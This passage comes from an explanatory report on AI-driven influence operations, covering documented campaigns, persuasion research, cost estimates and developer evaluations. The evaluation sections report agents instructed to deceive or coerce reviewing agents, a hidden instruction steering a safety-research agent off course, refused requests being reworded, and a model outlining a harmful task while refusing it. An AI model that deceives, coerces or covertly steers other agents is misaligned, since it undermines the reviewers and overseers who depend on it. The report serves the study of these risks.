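A conversation is a small feedback loop, because each reply depends on what the other person just wrote. If the agent sent its replies without approval, it ran that loop by itself, which would be the nearest thing to a closed persuasion loop in any of the companies' reports. But Anthropic describes the account as "AI-assisted", which leaves open whether someone checked the messages first. The network also had a committee that approved content, and its members updated the agent's memory files. Anthropic gives no sign that the agent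 compared its conversations to learn which arguments had worked and then used those arguments on the next contact.

#### Claims of real-time adaptation

Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, in 2025. They wrote that the company seemed to be collecting information from social media profiles and creating content that "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection". Its targets included Taiwan and Hong Kong, and it used one of DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

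"Adapts in real-time" could mean that a system changes its tone for each reader, follows the day's news, or drops arguments that have failed. Only the last requires measuring results. Company documents can also describe what a product is supposed to do, or what its makers want customers to believe. The Malaysian platform's documentation called it "military-grade", but Anthropic found no evidence that its messages had spread to real communities.

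Documented cases of agents revising a persuasion campaign based on the response are rare, possibly because the feedback is poor. A hacking agent gets an immediate result when it tries a stolen password, while an agent that has posted a hundred comments about a politician gets a few likes, some of them from other fake accounts. Operators' caution about models is probably not the reason, since Anthropic's September report also describes hackers whose agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with minimal supervision.

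The table shows who or what carried out the five steps in each case. "Unclear" means that the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Operation | Write and deliver | Observe | Choose and revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service, March 2025 | Model decided when accounts liked, commented or shared | Unclear | Unclear |
| GoLaxy documents | Software, for invented people | Software collected profiles | Real-time adaptation claimed |
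| Bangladeshi fake news | Software, with videos queued in advance | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| French agency's news sites | Software | No sign of it | People, for paying clients |
| Kenyan tweets | Model wrote, people probably posted | No sign of it | People |
| Malaysian platform | Software, with people directing it | Software, counting its own fake engagement | People |
| Iranian opposition network | Shared agent, with a committee approving content | Conversations, analysed with AI | Agent perhaps within conversations, people between them |
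| Israeli commercial network | Software wrote and posted comments | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Staff, with AI | Staff | Staff |
| Chinese data-centre campaign | Staff, with ChatGPT | Staff planned tests | Staff planned tests |
| Russian survey campaign | Staff, with some AI | Staff, through surveys | Unclear |
| Chinese and Iranian agents, 2026 | Agents | Unclear | Unclear |
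| IntelEye's accounts | Agents | Unclear | Unclear |

### How far the operations spread

Anthropic and OpenAI rate most influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution. It tracks whether material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it to other communities, other platforms and the mainstream media. An operation stays at the bottom of the scale if its posts circulate only among its own fake accounts, even if it posts a million times. A single article in a national newspaper can move it up several categories.

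| Category | Meaning | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the operation | Kenyan tweets, Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs |
| Two | Several platforms, with no sign of reaching real communities | French agency's news sites, Malaysian platform, Iranian opposition network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Bangladeshi fake news, Iranian state institutions, an Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, Rybar (top end), a fake Russian think tank (low end) |
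| Four | Mainstream media | Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic, campaign for an alleged cult leader in Argentina (low end), Russian articles in African news sites (low end) |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI put any of these operations in the top two Breakout categories, which are for even wider impact. Anthropic didn't rate the Russian state-media employees who used Claude to write and translate news, and OpenAI didn't rate China's "cyber special operations". Meta's August report doesn't give Breakout ratings for its cases.

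Automation doesn't seem to have determined how far an operation spread. The three operations in Category Four reached it through radio stations or news websites that already had audiences. In the Argentine case, several people used ChatGPT to defend Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian accused of leading a cult. Their Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites published some of their articles. The French agency's network of 70 sites and hundreds of accounts stayed in Category Two, though Anthropic says it intervened before the network could build a real audience.

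The scale also leaves room for judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. It put the Iranian opposition network, which had television and radio outlets, in Category Two. Someone who gave more weight to real audiences might have reversed the two ratings.

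A rating doesn't measure persuasive effect either. A Category Four article could leave every reader's opinion unchanged, and the agent that impersonated an activist might have persuaded several of his contacts without raising the operation's rating. For a persuasion loop, the scale is most useful as a rough guide to how many real people could have supplied feedback, and in most of these operations few could have.

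### What the companies can't see

Anthropic says that it can't directly observe an operation once it goes live. It can read the instructions for a fake news story, but it has to search the internet to find out who published the story and how readers reacted. OpenAI has the same problem. It matched Rybar's ChatGPT comments to posts on X and Telegram, but couldn't establish how they got there, for example whether a script or employees posted them.

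Platforms such as Meta have records of who saw a post and what they clicked, but not of the prompts that produced it, so they often can't know whether a person approved the post or whether clicks on earlier posts influenced it.

OpenAI and Meta both investigated one Russian campaign, but each saw different parts of it. Its operators invented the International Burke Institute, supposedly a group of experts in Israel, and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote only promotional posts, while 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copies of other people's work. Meta found that the campaign had spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram adverts, which OpenAI's report doesn't mention, and had about 200 followers on each platform. Meta's report alone would suggest that the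 campaign had almost no audience, but OpenAI found related Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from the operators. The Chinese user claimed in status reports that harassment had driven some dissidents to stop posting, and the Malaysian dashboards reported millions of views. Both operators had reasons to exaggerate, since staff want to impress their managers and companies their clients. OpenAI confirmed parts of the Chinese reports by finding matching hashtags and fake accounts, but neither company could verify the main claims about impact.

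The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they can publish only the ones they catch. This may make influence operations look clumsier than they are, since careless operators are easier to find. Some operations had little reach because a company banned them early. The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI, for example, needs data centres, and its June report was about a campaign against them, although it said the campaign didn't appear to have changed public opinion.

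To document a closed loop, an investigator would need to see the audience's response go into the model and a different message come out, with no person in between. Anthropic came closest to having this evidence in the Malaysian case, because the operators had used Claude to build their software. If they had asked Claude for a program that rewrote posts based on how each post performed, Anthropic could have seen the request. Anthropic reported dashboards and a system for rewriting news articles, but no connection between the two.

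With an open-weight model, an operator can keep the prompts and code on their own computer. The campaigns that The New York Times reported used such models, as did the Chinese police, who went ahead with their campaign against Takaichi after ChatGPT refused to help. An operator who wanted an agent to learn from the response to its posts would have good reason to do the same, and the platform hosting the posts would see only that they had changed.

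## How much a self-improving campaign could change opinion

Proof that an agent was rewriting its posts in response to its audience doesn't show whether the campaign changed many minds. Researchers mostly agree that AI can persuade people who pay attention to it in an experiment, but they disagree about how many people would pay attention outside one and how much of the effect would last until a vote.

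### Reasons to expect a large effect

Conversations with AI shifted British participants' opinions by about ten points, and an agent can hold thousands of such conversations at once. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost in 2025 at about five cents per conversation. An agent that runs many accounts could also make an opinion look more popular than it is, which a single chatbot can't do.

Some votes are also very close. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Velez and colleagues found only a tiny effect from eight weeks of covert argument, but they note that an effect that small could matter in a close election. But a campaign rarely knows in advance which vote will be that close, and many other things could also have changed the result of such a vote.

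Small effects might add up too. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that one campaign advert is a tiny share of the political communication a person meets in a lifetime, so it could have almost no measurable effect even if exposure and persuasion shaped nearly all of that person's political attitudes. Small experimental effects therefore don't show that persuasion never matters. But a single campaign also supplies only a tiny share of anyone's lifetime exposure, so it would gain little from this kind of accumulation. Velez and colleagues surveyed users in seven of the weeks in which the covert chatbot was arguing with them, and found no detectable effect in any survey and no clear upward trend.

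### Reasons to expect a small one

In a field experiment, a campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters during a real election and leaves others alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 such experiments and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine more, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

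An average effect of zero can hide campaigns that worked, and one of these used feedback. In a brief on the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a group that canvasses voters, ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters its conversations persuaded. In one state, using the results to decide whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than relying on polls, experience and intuition. People ran this feedback loop, and it changed the audience instead of the message. It also depended on controlled experiments, so an agent that could see only likes couldn't copy it.

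A chatbot conversation may be persuasive, but few people start one about politics. In the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections, only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. About 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. A covert campaign would usually have to find its audience on somebody else's platform, where login and verification systems hinder it. Hackenburg and colleagues expect those barriers to rise as AI becomes more powerful.

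Even people who are persuaded tend to drift back over the following months, and opponents can win some of them back sooner. But to cancel the campaign's effect, opponents have to reach the same people with messages that work about as well, and they may not reply to a covert campaign if they don't know it exists. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that it's uncertain how often AI persuasion would replace other persuasion. If a resident reads an agent's post about ambulances instead of a newspaper article making the same argument, the post has less effect than an experiment would suggest.

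### Producing propaganda and changing minds

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, distinguishes how AI helps people make propaganda from how that propaganda affects its audience. AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but it is still unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion. In DiResta's opening examples, which are about production, Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles. Their employers could consider this work successful even if it changed no reader's mind.

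*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) makes the best-known case that people have overestimated the effect on audiences. It argues that the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not happen in the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agrees that there was no widespread catastrophe but replies that this "should not be mistaken for stability". That caution is reasonable because the systems available in 2024 mostly wrote text on request, so the lack of large effects that year is weak evidence about agents that can run accounts.

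In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts newer evidence that AI has outperformed experienced fundraisers in an experiment, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder, and conversational skill doesn't help with people who never start a conversation.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if superhuman persuasion were available to every political campaign and intelligence agency, it should be visibly working somewhere, and finds no evidence that it is. This is a strong argument against very large effects, since polls would probably pick up a ten-point shift across an electorate. It is much weaker against small effects, because the companies that expose covert campaigns rarely measure what anyone believes, so a campaign that moved opinion by half a point could easily go unnoticed.

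In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) tries to combine the experimental and real-world evidence. Linch's best guess is that AI falls between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes mass persuasion and building relationships. That is lower than the experiments suggest, because Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact. But Linch also thinks experiments may understate what models can do, partly because researchers have to follow ethical rules that a manipulator would ignore.

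The claim that covert campaigns reach hardly anyone also has exceptions. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. OpenAI rated the two at 4 and 5 out of 6, and these were the first influence campaigns it had reported as high-impact, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. Like earlier operations that spread widely, they placed propaganda in established media outlets.

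### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues compared what it costs to persuade voters with chatbots and with ordinary advertising. In their first experiment, on 5,198 people, some participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, about whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that states charge their residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that they should. Each increased support by about 13 percentage points at first, but the effect had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

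The researchers then estimated the cost of reaching people outside an experiment. For the chatbot, they bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to it, and in a second round they offered $1 for doing so.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
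| Chatbot, with people recruited by adverts | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, with adverts and a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with people recruited on Prolific, a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because of the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advert's survey effect would remain when people saw it on YouTube. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest figure, 1%, for adverts, partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect.

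With the median answer of 14%, an advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot figures. If chatbots also kept only 1% of their effect, the cheapest would cost about $4,800 per persuaded voter. Chatbots probably need a smaller discount than adverts, since people who choose to have a conversation are already attentive. But there should be some discount, because when the researchers read the conversations, they found that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than those on Prolific.

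This calculation also counts voters as persuaded for coming to support a policy, not for switching candidates. Kalla, who worked on both studies, found with Broockman that campaign contact had no average effect on choice of candidate, and if the effect is zero, spending more would not change it.

Chatbots were also harder to scale up. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on Meta, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers calculated that showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes, and that having the chatbot talk to every active American user of Prolific would gain 5,500. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people, gaining 21,000 votes under the 1% assumption or almost 300,000 under the 14% assumption.

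Newer models are more persuasive, which would lower the chatbot cost figures. Automation would lower them less, because computing accounted for five cents of the $3.68 cost of a conversation, and nearly all the rest paid for people's attention. An agent that wrote and tested its own messages at no cost would still have to buy that attention or attract it in a social media feed.

### An estimate for the bus-lane vote

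The competing arguments can go into one sum:

net votes = people reached × share who attend × effect × share that lasts − votes won by opponents

Suppose 200,000 people will vote on the bus lane. The residents' agent gets its posts into the feeds of 100,000 of them, and 10% of those actually read one. Reading it raises support by two percentage points, and 40% of that gain lasts until the vote. The campaign then wins

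100,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 80 votes

If the car-park owner's campaign wins 40 votes for the other side, the residents are left with a net gain of 40, or 0.02% of the votes.

Now suppose that feedback makes the residents' messages 40% more persuasive. This is a generous assumption, since it matches the gain that testing would have brought in the 2018 American elections and is about four times the gain in 2020. The residents' campaign wins 112 votes instead of 80, and the opposing campaign still wins 40, so the residents' net gain is 72. If the car-park owner has an equally good agent, the opposing campaign wins 56 votes and the residents' net gain is 56. Feedback therefore adds between 16 and 32 votes to the residents' net gain.

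All these inputs are assumptions, so the next table varies each one while holding the others at their middle values. The votes shown are those the campaign wins, before subtracting the votes its opponents win.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Votes won, from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 2,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2 to 160 |
| Share who attend | 2% | 10% | 30% | 16 to 240 |
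| Effect on those who attend | 1 point | 2 points | 7 points | 40 to 280 |
| Share that lasts | 15% | 40% | 100% | 30 to 200 |
| Gain from feedback | None | None | 40% | 80 to 112 |

The estimate uses effects ranging from roughly that of a campaign advert to that of a 200-word message in a paid experiment, and it treats one point on an opinion scale as one percentage point of the vote. The lowest figure for the share of the effect that lasts comes from the ten-month follow-up of AI conversations, and the highest applies to people who read a post on the day they vote. The figures for the share of people who pay attention are guesses.

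Reach makes the most difference because its high value is a hundred times its low value. This range reflects how widely audiences vary online. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content. If a campaign could afford to guarantee an audience of 50,000, its reach would be less uncertain and attention would matter most.

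Feedback would help more if it improved something other than the wording. If the agent could target posts as successfully as Working America targeted its visits, which is doubtful, it would win about 300 votes instead of 80. If it learned to reach twice as many people, it would win 160, but if it did so by choosing posts that were half as persuasive, it would still win only 80.

Conversations would add few votes. If the agent invited the same 100,000 people to talk, and they accepted at the rate Chen and colleagues found on Meta, it would have about 900 conversations. With a lasting effect of five percentage points, those would produce about 45 votes.

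With every input at its highest value and no opponents, the campaign would win 4,200 votes without feedback and 5,880 with it. The larger figure is nearly 3% of the total, which could decide a close vote. With every input at its lowest value, the campaign would win less than one vote. The range is too wide to predict the result of a real campaign, but a defender who could measure only one input would learn most from the number of people reached.

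### Harms that need no change of opinion

A campaign can do damage even if it changes nobody's mind. In several such cases, an agent can directly observe the reaction its operator wants, so feedback could be more useful than it is for persuasion.

#### False impressions of what others think

If two hundred invented neighbours write to the council to oppose the bus lane, councillors may count them as real opponents and drop it, even if no real resident has changed their view. Pretending to be human, however, adds little persuasive power in a single conversation. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was a person or an AI.

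A campaign can also change what people talk about. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University describe measuring this for Storm-1516, a Russian operation that pays influencers to spread invented stories. They followed 11 stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could count posts on X containing both names and compare them with all posts about him.

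On average, the invented story accounted for about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared. That figure doesn't separate people who believed the story from those who mocked or debunked it, and the study doesn't show that anyone thought worse of him. Linvill argues that talk alone can be powerful, because politicians may mistake it for public opinion. People planned this operation, but an agent could count posts in the same way within hours. If the campaign's only aim were to get people talking, that count would measure its success directly.

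#### Harassment

Someone who receives hundreds of hostile replies may stop posting, even if the replies convince nobody. The Chinese "cyber special operations" staff claimed to have silenced some dissidents this way. Software can easily detect when someone stops posting. People leave social networks for many reasons, so the cause is uncertain, but the result is still easier to measure than a change of belief. Harassment also doesn't need to reach many people, whereas limited reach severely restricts persuasion. A campaign can succeed by silencing a single journalist or witness.

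#### Distrust of online discussion

People who expect fakes can start to reject real things. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake, although thousands of people had attended and journalists had taken their own pictures. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted the irony that the claim followed months of public warnings about AI deception. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, considers a steady erosion of trust in institutions more dangerous than a swung election.

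Researchers have reason to be careful with their estimates. If they exaggerate what persuasive agents can do, residents may dismiss a real neighbour's complaint about a bus lane as the work of a machine.

#### Polluted sources for chatbots

False text on the web can end up in a chatbot's answers if developers collect it as training data or if the chatbot finds it in a search. Most of the available evidence is about searches. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that mainstream news had barely covered. Of 128 answers from each model on contested matters, about 70% repeated disputed or false claims from websites aligned with the Kremlin. The researchers chose those topics because reliable coverage was missing, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower.

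AI tools can also repeat a campaign's claims about a prominent subject if the claims are new. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who would have ignored an anonymous video might believe the same accusation from an AI assistant she uses every day.

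Some organisations now appear to write for chatbots. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank created by marketers hired by Israel's government. It published over 100 reports in just over a week. Such reports need few readers if chatbots summarise them for people who ask. Their influence could last longer if they get into training data, because deleting a web page doesn't remove what a trained model has learned from it.

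An agent could check its progress by asking the chatbot a question and reading the answer, which takes seconds and needs no human audience. This feedback is much clearer than a handful of likes, but it doesn't show whether people who get the same answer believe it.

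## How models are tested for this ability

The car-park owner needs a model that can persuade residents, is willing to impersonate them, and can run a campaign of two hundred invented neighbours without help. Developers and outside researchers test for these separately because a model may have some and not others. For example, a persuasive model may refuse to pose as anybody, while one that agrees to everything may lose control of its accounts within a day. Many of the results below concern Anthropic's Claude models, and other companies' models may behave differently.

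### Whether a model can persuade

In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI used three persuasion tests that are now mainly of historical interest. In ChangeMyView, models replied to posts from the Reddit forum of that name, and human raters compared their replies with replies written by people. In MakeMeSay, one model tried to get another to say a secret word without the other guessing the word. In MakeMePay, one model played a con artist and tried to get money from another.

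The last two tests had a clear result, which was whether the target said the word or made the payment, but the target was a model. The first test used people only to judge how persuasive a reply seemed. Google DeepMind has since tested for harmful manipulation with human participants. Trials with a control group, such as those of Hackenburg and colleagues, remain the most direct way to measure persuasive effect. They cost far more than having two models talk to each other, so developers still use simulated targets for much of their testing.

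### Persuading another model

The largest recent test of this kind is *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In three of its five scenarios, one agent asked a reviewing agent to approve something the reviewer should have rejected, such as code with a security flaw. The reviewer had a written policy to check the request against. The researchers told the first agent to use honest persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, it had tools that could cause trouble for the reviewer or put a named person at risk of harm.

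| Instruction to the first agent | Increase in approvals, all runs | Increase in runs where the agent used the tactic and broke no other instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 percentage points | 35.5 percentage points |
| Persuade | 18.9 percentage points | 17.7 percentage points |
| Coerce | 5.7 percentage points | 15.0 percentage points |

Part of each increase may come from persistence. An agent told to exert influence could keep arguing after a rejection, whereas the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

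The agents told to persuade were also told not to make things up, but 57% of their runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of the comparison runs. The effect was about the same when the researchers excluded the runs with false claims, so those claims don't explain it. Still, a test that tells a model to persuade doesn't necessarily measure honest persuasion.

Reviewers were much better at resisting threats than lies. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and they never gave a threat as their reason for approving. A developer who tests a model only against obvious pressure could therefore overestimate how well it resists influence.

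In another scenario, two agents worked together on AI safety research, and one had a hidden instruction to steer the other towards an unproductive topic. With this instruction, the share of runs in which the second agent changed direction rose by 21 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to influence a copy of itself, the increase was over 62 points.

These results don't show how well the same models would persuade people. A reviewing agent reads every word and has to give a decision, while a resident can scroll past. The reviewing agent also starts each run with no memory of the first agent and has no friends who would disapprove if it changed its mind. In the code review, reviewers sometimes accepted claims about how the software would run that the first agent couldn't have known to be true, then repeated them as facts. People also believe false claims, but not necessarily the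 same ones.

The choice of target model also changes the result. In a scenario about scheduling a meeting, persuasion raised the share of runs that ended with the first agent's preferred time from 3% to 36%, but another 35% ended with no meeting. Most of those failures happened when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it offered a compromise that the first agent rejected. If three language models respond this differently, a test that uses only one of them as the target can't show how the public would respond.

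The results matter more directly for campaigns that have to get past an AI system. If a platform used an agent to review adverts and let advertisers argue with it, a deceptive campaign agent might persuade the reviewing agent to approve its advert.

### Whether a model will agree to help

The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which Kowal and others designed in 2025, tests whether a model is willing to try to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. One model plays the persuader and another the listener, while a third judges whether the persuader made an attempt. It doesn't matter how realistically the simulated listener responds, because only the attempt is judged.

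Other tests count refusals. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half ask for something harmful, such as election misinformation, and half ask for something legitimate, such as campaign material. The legitimate half matters because a model could get a perfect score on the harmful half by refusing everything. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

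The same models did worse in conversations that simulated how someone might build an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, shows a similar gap. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. The results below are for models without the instructions and filters that Anthropic adds in its own products.

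| Model | Harmless responses to single harmful election requests | Appropriate responses in longer election conversations | Refusals of malicious computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 99.7% | 90% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 91% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 84.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 93% | 85.7% |

Mythos 5.1's score in the first column means one failure in 300. The differences between models in the second column are within the margin of error. The third column covers 112 tasks for an agent that can operate a computer, including surveillance, spreading harmful content and large-scale abuse, so it is only partly about influence operations. Because the columns use different tasks, comparing them doesn't prove that a given request becomes more likely to succeed when someone spreads it over several messages, but it does show that a near-perfect score on single requests is weak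 evidence of how a model behaves in longer conversations or as an agent.

A model can also fail partially. In one conversation, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. Mythos 5.1 refused every time, but while refusing it described how someone could compile one. Anthropic acknowledges that this could make the task easier. In another conversation, a user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked just as well outside the novel.

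Newer models don't always refuse malicious requests more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, reports that the model got worse at handling longer conversations about influence operations. As a coding or computer-use agent, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

These tests work best when the harmful purpose is visible in the conversation. The operators of the Malaysian platform asked Claude for dashboards, and they reworded requests that it had refused. They or a shoe shop could ask for software that measures which posts do well. Refusing all such requests would stop many honest campaigns along with a few dishonest ones.

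Developers don't want a model to refuse ordinary political persuasion either. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which includes requests to argue for a position, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. The residents' group could probably get help with its bus-lane adverts from either model. A refusal rate also doesn't measure what an operator can do with an open-weight model after removing its safeguards, as several of the groups behind 2026's agent campaigns had done.

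### Running a campaign from start to finish

If a model refuses to run a covert campaign, testers learn nothing about whether it could have run one. Anthropic therefore tests a "helpful-only" version, which has had less of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The company gives it tools for opening accounts, posting and tracking results on simulated social media platforms, and tells it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The simulation includes obstacles such as account bans and limits on posting.

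In one of two test scenarios, the model has to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting while making the effort look like a grassroots movement. In the other, it has to find divisions between demographic groups and worsen them with emotional messages.

Anthropic first ran this test before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a test summary from the model's *System Card* (2026), gives the average share of 70 success criteria that each helpful-only version met.

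| Scenario | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter suppression | 41.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | 34.0% | 33.7% | 42.1% |

At that point, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview would need substantial human direction for most steps. It was weak at managing a network of invented people, coordinating their posts and manipulating targets on a large scale. Outside evaluators agreed. The version with full safety training refused from the start and completed almost nothing.

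Anthropic had changed the test by July, when it released Opus 5. The newer version has three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of invented people, the platforms and the length of the campaign. The model attempts each scenario eight times at each level, or 48 times in all. The scores below are medians out of 32 at the hardest level, so they can't be compared with the percentages from April.

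| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

In July, Anthropic judged that the helpful-only Opus 5 was "well below" what it would take to run an autonomous operation. Less than six weeks later, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with that ability, though the polarisation score had risen by only 2.5 points. Either a small rise in the score reflects a large gain in ability, or the July wording was too confident. Anthropic doesn't say where the range begins or how much the eight attempts varied. Opus 5.5 later did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 but better than Opus 5.

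Mythos 5.1 is also close to the maximum score, so it would be hard to distinguish from a much more capable model on this test. Language models play the public, as in the simulations by Olejnik and others. Here the campaigner and its audience are both versions of Claude, so they may rate the same arguments as good.

An agent in this test can carry out all five steps of the loop because its tools include a way to track results. But the score covers the whole operation, so a model can score high by replacing banned accounts and keeping to a schedule, without learning which messages work. To measure the value of feedback, Anthropic would have to rerun the test with the tracking tool returning meaningless numbers and see how far the scores fell.

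### What a result changes

Developers set thresholds in advance so that a test result has consequences. Anthropic has two such thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

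A percentage for human oversight is hard to interpret unless the developer says which decisions it counts. A person who makes 5% of the decisions might only pay for accounts, or might choose every target.

Anthropic classified Mythos 5.1's Tier 2 result as "inconclusive" because the test was near its ceiling and had no human targets. The company released the model with its usual safety training, and said it was strengthening its safeguards and developing a more realistic test. The lack of human targets was a sound reason, since nobody had shown that the simulated campaigns would work on people. But because Tier 2 depends on effects on people, no score on a test without them can show that a model has reached it, and the worst result a model can get is "inconclusive".

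A developer could instead treat a model as having reached the threshold until a better test shows otherwise. That would be safer if the ability is real, but it would burden the developer because of a simulation that may exaggerate the danger. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the system card for a later Claude model, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's biological tests and wants the company to say what higher number would have triggered the next threshold. The same question applies to tests of influence campaigns.

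In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracked only severe risks that met several conditions, including that the harm be measurable and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning.

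There is a reasonable case for managing persuasion risks through rules on use instead of a capability threshold. Persuasion has many legitimate uses, and a campaign that slowly changes opinions is unlike a weapon that could kill thousands of people in a day. Rules on use also cover a determined operator using a weak model, which a capability threshold would miss. But a company can investigate misuse only on services it can observe, and usually only after the campaign has started. A capability test can give warning before a model's release.

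Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The threshold depends on the effect on people, so a model that ran two hundred accounts perfectly but persuaded nobody wouldn't obviously meet it, although Anthropic's Tier 1, which is about infrastructure, would cover that model.

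#### The European rules

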